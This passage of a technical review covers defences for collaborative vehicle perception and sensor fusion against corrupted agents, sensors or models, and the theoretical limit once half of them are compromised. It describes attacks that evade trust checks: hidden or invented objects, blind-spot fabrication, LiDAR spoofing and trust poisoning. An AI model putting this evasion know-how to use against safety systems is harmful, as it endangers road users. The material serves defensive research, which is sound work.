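The paper's proof that this keeps both error rates low has a mistake. Suppose clean scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 and contaminated scores between 0.2 and 0.4. The 95th percentile of the clean scores is 0.88 and the 5th percentile of the contaminated scores is 0.21, so the midpoint is 0.545. Under the theorem, at most 5% of clean groups should fail, but 11% of clean scores are below 0.545. The proof also assumes that scores within each list are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker who reacts to the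 threshold would violate that assumption.

### Small lies and blind spots

A test of the whole scene can miss a change to one object. Suppose a vehicle detects 20 objects and accepts any merged result that preserves at least 70% of them. An attacker can hide the one car that matters for a left turn and lower that share by only 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a subtle but dangerous attack could bypass ROBOSAC, though they knew of none at the time.

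Several papers from 2026 describe such attacks. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* argues that whole-scene checks miss small shifts in an object's position, and proposes separate checks on the objects that matter most for safety. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues trained an attack to choose where, when and for how long to insert false information. The attack reduced the success rates of existing defences by up to 62%. Some of the attack's developers also worked on CP-Guard.

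Blind spots are harder to defend because the vehicle has no result of its own to check against its teammates' reports, yet this is where collaboration is most useful. A real car that a teammate reports behind a truck and an invented one can produce the same disagreement, so a threshold strict enough to reject the invented car would also reject the real one. In the CP-uniGuard paper, Hu and colleagues note that attackers who coordinate a false object in a blind spot may escape detection. They suggest checking whether the object moves plausibly over time, and randomising the defence so that attackers can't stay just inside the threshold, but they have not yet tested either idea.

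### Tracking trust over time

Evidence from many frames can expose an attacker whose messages each look acceptable on their own. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that estimates how much to trust each agent and each reported object. A central computer receives detections from vehicles and roadside sensors without assuming that any particular agent is honest.

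For each agent, MATE keeps a tally A of supporting evidence and a tally B of opposing evidence. Its trust in the agent is A/(A + B), the average of what statisticians call a Beta distribution. In every frame, MATE updates the tallies in three steps:

1. It uses each agent's LiDAR data to work out which areas the agent can see, so that a hidden object doesn't count against it.
2. It compares the agent's reports with the combined picture. Reporting a trusted object adds to A, and missing one in plain view adds mostly to B.
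3. It updates its trust in each object in the same way, giving more weight to agents it already trusts.

The tallies also drift back towards their starting values, because an attacker can take over an honest agent at any time. MATE gives agents with low trust less influence when it combines positions.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested three simulated attacks on teams of four agents. They measured an error score that rises with misplaced, missing and invented objects. When one agent invented stationary objects, MATE removed 94% of the error the attack added. When two agents invented moving objects, the average reduction was 76%. In the third test, one agent hid two objects. The combined picture hardly changed because other agents could see the objects, but MATE still identified the attacker.

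The result with half the team compromised is encouraging, but the two attackers did not coordinate. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that several agents reporting the same false object would support one another's trust scores. Giving known agents higher starting trust could counter this, but Hallyburton and Pajic leave testing it to later work. MATE also needs overlapping views, because it can't check an object that only one agent can see.

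*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix another weakness, which comes from pooling all the evidence about an agent. Suppose an agent correctly reports 19 objects and hides one in every frame. If all evidence counts equally, the system's trust in the agent settles near 95%, no matter how long it watches. MATE can weight evidence against an agent more heavily, but here the weight would have to exceed 19 to bring trust below one half. At that weight, trust in an honest agent that missed 5% of objects would also fall below one half.

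Their system, SABER, keeps MATE's overall score and adds a separate score for each suspicious pair of agent and object. To find these pairs, it keeps a running total that rises when an agent misses an object it should see and falls when the agent reports it. Suppose honest agents miss an object in 5% of frames and SABER tests for agents that miss it in 50%. Each miss then adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, and each report subtracts 0.64, but the total never goes below zero. Three misses in a row bring it from zero to 6.9, while reports soon cancel an isolated miss.

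Once the total passes a limit, SABER compares the agent's reports on that object with those of the other agents. It caps the agent's overall trust at the lowest score for any suspicious pair, so the 19 correct reports can't make up for the hidden car. This approach suits persistent attacks, which can do more harm than brief ones. Liu and colleagues cite a tracking system running at 30 frames per second that drops a known object only after 60 missed frames in a row.

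SABER's detection rate for attackers who inserted false objects into feature maps was up to 96 percentage points higher than ROBOSAC's, so ROBOSAC must have caught at most 4% of them where the gap was widest. SABER also raised fewer false alarms. But Liu and colleagues assume a single compromised agent. SABER judges each agent by the others' reports, so two attackers who hide the same object could make an honest agent look suspicious.

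### Attacks on the source of comparison

An attacker can cause a group of vehicles to distrust an honest member without hacking any of them. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed specially designed objects in a scene so that honest vehicles detected different things. The defence attributed the disagreement to one vehicle and reduced its trust, in some cases until the group excluded it, even though the attack ratio among the vehicles was zero. As a first remedy, the researchers leave disputed areas out of the trust calculation, which cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. However, a vehicle that lies about an object also creates a disputed area, so the remedy can also discard evidence against real attackers.

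ROBOSAC and CP-Guard also rely on the vehicle's own detections as a correct reference. An attacker who fires false laser pulses at the vehicle's LiDAR can corrupt that reference, and the vehicle may then reject its honest teammates. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous frame's result as the reference instead. In the paper's tests, detections in consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely more than 0.3 with one.

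Their method splits all the vehicles, including the receiving one, into two groups per frame and tests each group against the previous frame. With k attackers, a random group has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of containing none. If a quarter of the groups pass, there are probably two attackers, and they are likely to be the vehicles that never appear in a passing group. As evidence builds up, the method groups the most suspicious vehicles together, so the other group is more often free of attackers. The method averages 2.5 tests per frame and restores precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack.

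The method assumes that the first frame is correct and that the attackers remain the same. An attacker who changes the scene gradually might keep consecutive frames similar enough to pass, and each accepted frame would become the reference for the next. Li and colleagues had already tried comparing with the previous output in ROBOSAC. This comparison raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but reduced the share of frames in which the vehicle found a clean group in time from 98% to 85%.

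## Can anything be guaranteed once half or more of the models are corrupted?

No way of combining the models' outputs can guarantee the right answer if an attacker fully controls half of the models that bear on the question. This is why the defences for vehicle teams use something besides the teammates' latest messages, such as the vehicle's own detections or a record of past behaviour. Guarantees beyond one half exist, but each either is for something weaker than a single right answer or adds an assumption about the attacker.

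### Why one half is the limit

Suppose two of four models output "stop sign" and the other two output "no entry". If an attacker controls two of the models, the sign could be either one, depending on which pair is corrupted. The reasoner receives the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

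The same happens with an odd number of models once f exceeds n/2. With 25 models and f = 13, a count of 13 for "no entry" and 12 for "stop sign" could mean that the 13 models are corrupted or that the 12 are.

The argument fails when fewer than half of the models can be corrupted. Two explanations of the same reports can each involve at most f corrupted models, so together they involve at most 2f. If 2f is less than n, at least one model is honest under both explanations. That model gave only one report, so if honest models are always right, both explanations lead to the same answer.

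Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, prove the same limit for physical measurements. Each vehicle in their platoon measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with n sensors, such as radars and LiDARs, and an attacker can change f of the readings to any value. The vehicle can recover the distance only if n − 2f is at least 1 (the paper writes N − 2q), so three or four sensors tolerate one attack and five tolerate two. The limit applies at each moment, so the vehicle can still recover the distance if an attacker hits every sensor in turn, as long as no more than f are hit at once. Their example is a laser with a beam so narrow that it can affect only one camera at a time.

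### Comparing groups of sensors

If three sensors have no noise and one is under attack, the two honest readings match exactly, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out. Real sensors disagree slightly even when all are honest. Yang and Lv deal with this by comparing subsets:

1. Form every possible group of n − f sensors.
2. Average each group's readings, and find the reading in the group that is furthest from the average.
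3. Use the average of the group in which that largest gap is smallest.

If noise never moves an honest reading by more than ν, the error is at most 3ν, whatever the attacker does. At least one group contains only honest sensors. Its readings and their average all lie within ν of the truth, so its largest gap is at most 2ν, and the chosen group's largest gap can't be larger. The chosen group contains at least n − 2f honest sensors, which is at least one. An honest sensor's reading is within ν of the truth and, in the chosen group, within 2ν of the average, so that average is within 3ν of the truth.

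A slightly false reading can still enter the average that Yang and Lv describe as attack-free. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, ν is 0.5 metres, and two uncorrupted sensors read 19.5 and 20.5. If an attacker makes the third sensor read 40, the attack has no effect, because the method picks the two uncorrupted sensors. If the attacker makes it read 21.4, that reading is closer to 20.5 than 19.5 is, so the method averages 20.5 and 21.4 to get 20.95. The error is 0.95 metres, within the bound of 1.5 metres.

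The number of groups grows quickly, from 10 for five sensors with two under attack to 462 for 11 with five and over five million for 25 with 12. Comparing groups is unnecessary when the sensors all measure a single distance. If an attacker controls fewer than half of them, the median lies within the range of the honest readings, so its error is at most ν. In the example, the median is 20.5. An average that trims close to half of the readings from each end has the same advantage, since it keeps little except the middle value. Comparing groups is more useful when the sensors measure different parts of a system, because their combined readings then have no meaningful median.

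### Systems that evolve over time

Secure state estimation means working out a system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, from readings that an attacker has partly falsified. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) treats this as a form of error correction. In a noiseless linear system where an attacker can corrupt any f sensors, exact recovery is possible only if the readings over time still determine the state after any 2f sensors are removed.

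The number is 2f for the same reason as before. Suppose two different histories of the system would produce the same readings from every sensor outside some group of 2f. If the first history is true, an attacker can make half of the group report the second. If the second is true, an attacker can make the other half report the first. All the readings are then the same in both cases.

Nakahira and Mo (2018) show in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* that keeping the error bounded requires less. The system only has to remain detectable after any 2f sensors are removed, which means any part of the state that the remaining sensors can't determine must settle on its own. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for linear systems with bounded noise.

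One test system is a ground vehicle that moves in a straight line. Friction makes an error in its estimated speed die out, but an error in its estimated position persists. Position sensors alone are enough to estimate both, because changes in position reveal the speed, so three of them tolerate one attack. Adding ten speed sensors doesn't increase the number of attacks tolerated, because speed readings can't show where the vehicle started. Two false position sensors out of the 13 sensors, or 15%, can still make the vehicle's position impossible to determine.

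If every part of a system settles down by itself, an estimator can ignore all its sensors and still have a bounded error. An attacker who controls every sensor can't affect that estimate, but the bound may be too wide to be useful.

Nakahira and Mo reach the limit by running one estimator for every group of n − f sensors. Each estimator predicts its sensors' next readings, and the system permanently discards a group once its prediction errors exceed what noise could cause. The system then combines the estimates from the remaining groups. A group with a false sensor can remain, but it shares at least n − 2f honest sensors with the all-honest group. Both groups' estimates must fit those sensors' readings, which keeps them close.

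*Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) compares each larger group's estimate with those of the smaller groups inside it. If the smaller groups have n − 2f sensors, every larger group contains at least one smaller group whose sensors are all honest. With 25 sensors and f = 5, this adds 3,268,760 smaller groups to the 53,130 larger ones. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) also requires n to exceed 2f and requires a similar combinatorial amount of computation. Logic solvers can often avoid checking every group, but Nakahira and Mo note that the solvers' worst case is still combinatorial.

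*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports recovering the state with more than half of the sensors under attack, provided that removing any f sensors, where f is the number attacked, leaves enough to determine the state. Three sensors that measure the same distance meet this condition for f = 2. But if two of them report the same false distance, the readings are identical to those from two correct sensors and one corrupted sensor. The result therefore can't hold for every coordinated attack and must depend on some further restriction.

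### The limit for each quantity

In a modular pipeline, the limit applies separately to each quantity the system estimates. If only three of 25 models provide evidence about a sign's shape, an attacker who corrupts two of those three (8% of all models) can decide the shape, even though the other 23 models are uncorrupted. Spreading 25 models evenly over five unrelated quantities gives each quantity five models, so the whole system tolerates two corruptions instead of 12.

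PrimateNet has an even smaller margin. Suppose a hijacked gorilla model reports "no" for a photograph of a gorilla, and all the other models are correct. The system receives "yes" for "greater ape" and "ape" and "no" for everything else. It would receive the same 25 reports for a photograph of an orangutan if the orangutan model were hijacked, or of a chimpanzee if the chimpanzee model were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not separate these three animals once an attacker has completely fooled the gorilla model. The reports also break no rule, because the rules require every gorilla to be a greater ape but don't require every greater ape to be a gorilla, orangutan or chimpanzee.

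If the correct reports of d models depend on which of two answers is true, the system can tell those answers apart as long as fewer than d/2 of those models are corrupt.

| Animals to tell apart | Models that differ, d | Corruptions tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla and orangutan | 2 | 0 |
| Gorilla and siamang | 4 | 1 |
| Gorilla and titi monkey | 6 | 2 |

A guarantee about the exact animal therefore fails if even one model, or 4% of them, is arbitrarily corrupted, though a guarantee that the animal is an ape rather than a monkey can tolerate more. The certified scores at attack ratios of 10% to 50% don't contradict this, because they were computed with a limit on how far the attacker could perturb each model's input.

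### Accepting less than one right answer

A system that may decline to answer can avoid wrong answers even when well over half of its models are corrupted. Suppose it answers only when at least k of n models agree, and honest models are always right. A false answer then needs at least k corrupted models, but n − k + 1 are enough to prevent any answer. With 25 models and k = 20, for example, a false answer needs at least 20 corrupted models, but 6 can prevent any answer.

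| Votes required | No wrong answer with up to | Right answer assured with up to |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 corrupted | 12 corrupted |
| 17 | 16 corrupted | 8 corrupted |
| 21 | 20 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
| 25 | 24 corrupted | 0 corrupted |

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) assumes only that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any f sensors are removed, whereas correction requires this after any 2f are removed.

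Another option is to keep every answer that could be right given the models' votes. If at most 15 of 25 models are corrupt, at least 10 are honest, so the right answer has at least 10 votes. At most two answers can have that many. If both are signs that require the car to stop, it should stop whichever one is right.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) takes this approach to physical systems. It describes the full set of plausible states and gives a control method that guarantees safety even if the error in the estimated state has no limit. Such a guarantee needs an action that is safe in every plausible state. If half the sensors show the car ahead at 20 metres and half show it at 60, braking as if it were at 20 is safe in both cases. But if half show an obstacle on the left and half show it on the right, steering either way could cause a crash.

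Finding the plausible states also takes a lot of computation. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that one way to compute them is to go through every possible attack set. The set of plausible states may also become too large to be useful. Niazi and colleagues prove that their range of possible states stays bounded over time when fewer than half of the sensors are under attack, but they have no such proof for larger attacks.

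A cautious fallback also depends on the measurements that trigger it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines safety mechanisms for learned controllers in radio networks. It finds that the safety guarantee can fail suddenly even as the recovered state loses accuracy gradually.

### Bounded corruption and trusted sensors

The proof of the limit assumes that an attacker can make a model's output look exactly as it would if another answer were true. A bound on how far the attacker can move each output can rule this out. Suppose honest models output 0.9 when there is a stop sign and 0.1 when there isn't. If an attacker can move each output by at most 0.3, it stays at or above 0.6 when there is a sign and at or below 0.4 when there isn't, so the system gives the right answer even with all its models under attack. If the attacker can move each output by 0.4, both ranges include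 0.5, and the guarantee no longer holds. The stock-news certificates with every model under attack relied on a bound of this kind, which would not hold for a hijacked model.

A trusted sensor also removes the ambiguity, because an attacker can't make its readings agree with false ones. *Secure Fusion Estimation Against FDI Sensor Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2022) divides sensors into secure "strong-defense" sensors and any number of "weak-defense" sensors, which an attacker may control. The method pairs each weak sensor with strong ones and estimates the system's state and the false signal together, so operators need to protect only a few sensors.

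Their calculations ignore any correlation between the false signals and the system's past states. They call this a worst case, but an attacker who can observe the system could create such a correlation. A correction factor may reduce the resulting error. The method minimises the average squared error under these assumptions, so it doesn't certify the system against every attack.

The guarantee depends heavily on how the operator chooses the trusted sensors. The operator can physically protect some sensors and trust those. Chen and colleagues also suggest running an attack detector and trusting the sensors it is most confident about. If that detector relies on agreement between sensors, a corrupted majority could end up on the trusted list. ROBOSAC avoids this choice by trusting the vehicle's own view. But a trusted sensor generally protects only the quantities it measures, so the vehicle's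 view can't confirm what a teammate sees behind a truck.

### Rules that expose false reports

Rules make it possible to check models against one another even when the models measure different things. In the stock-news system, yesterday's price, today's price and the percentage change must be consistent. If the true values are 100, 90 and a fall of 10%, changing only today's price to 95 breaks a rule, but an attacker who also changes the fall to 5% makes the three values consistent again.

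Some false reports need less coordination. One model extracts both prices, so an attacker who hijacks it can report 50 and 45. The fall is still 10%, and the rules can't detect an error that changes both prices in proportion because they check only how the prices relate to each other.

Rules can raise d, the number of reports that separate two answers, but d can never exceed the total number of models. Against a fully coordinated attacker, rules can therefore bring a quantity's limit closer to half of all the models in the system, but never above half. If more than half are corrupted, rules help only if the attackers can't produce a consistent false account, perhaps because they act separately or don't control the models they would need.

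### Trust signals from outside

A system can also tolerate a corrupted majority if it has evidence from outside the reports about which members are corrupted. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 agents, of which 30 (60%) were malicious. Each legitimate agent started with a number between −4 and 4 and repeatedly averaged it with its neighbours' numbers. When malicious agents attacked, they always sent 4.

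Each agent also received a trust score between 0 and 1 with every message. In practice, such scores could be based on the direction and other physical features of the wireless signal. The scores averaged 0.7 for legitimate messages and 0.3 for attacks, but they overlapped so much that a single score was often weak evidence. Each agent therefore added up the scores for each neighbour and ignored any neighbour whose total fell too far below the highest total. The permitted gap after t scores was about √(t ln t).

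An agent that attacks every time falls behind by 0.4 per message on average, so it passes the permitted gap after about 19 messages. An agent that attacks half the time falls behind by 0.2 per message and takes about 120 messages to pass it. In the simulations, agents detected constant attackers at around step 20. The proof requires malicious agents to attack often enough for the gap to be detectable, and legitimate agents to form a connected network among themselves.

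In 100 runs of each of four attack patterns, the legitimate agents came close to agreement by step 200. But the number they agreed on differed from the one they would have reached without attackers, because averaging began at step 25, before they had identified every malicious agent. Akgün and colleagues guarantee eventual agreement, but the agreed value may fall outside the range of the legitimate agents' starting numbers. Waiting longer before averaging tightens the bound on how far the agreed value can deviate.

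Wireless evidence can show that a message comes from a real robot at its claimed location, but not that the robot's camera identified an object correctly. A legitimate robot would therefore keep its high trust score even if an attack made its camera misidentify objects.
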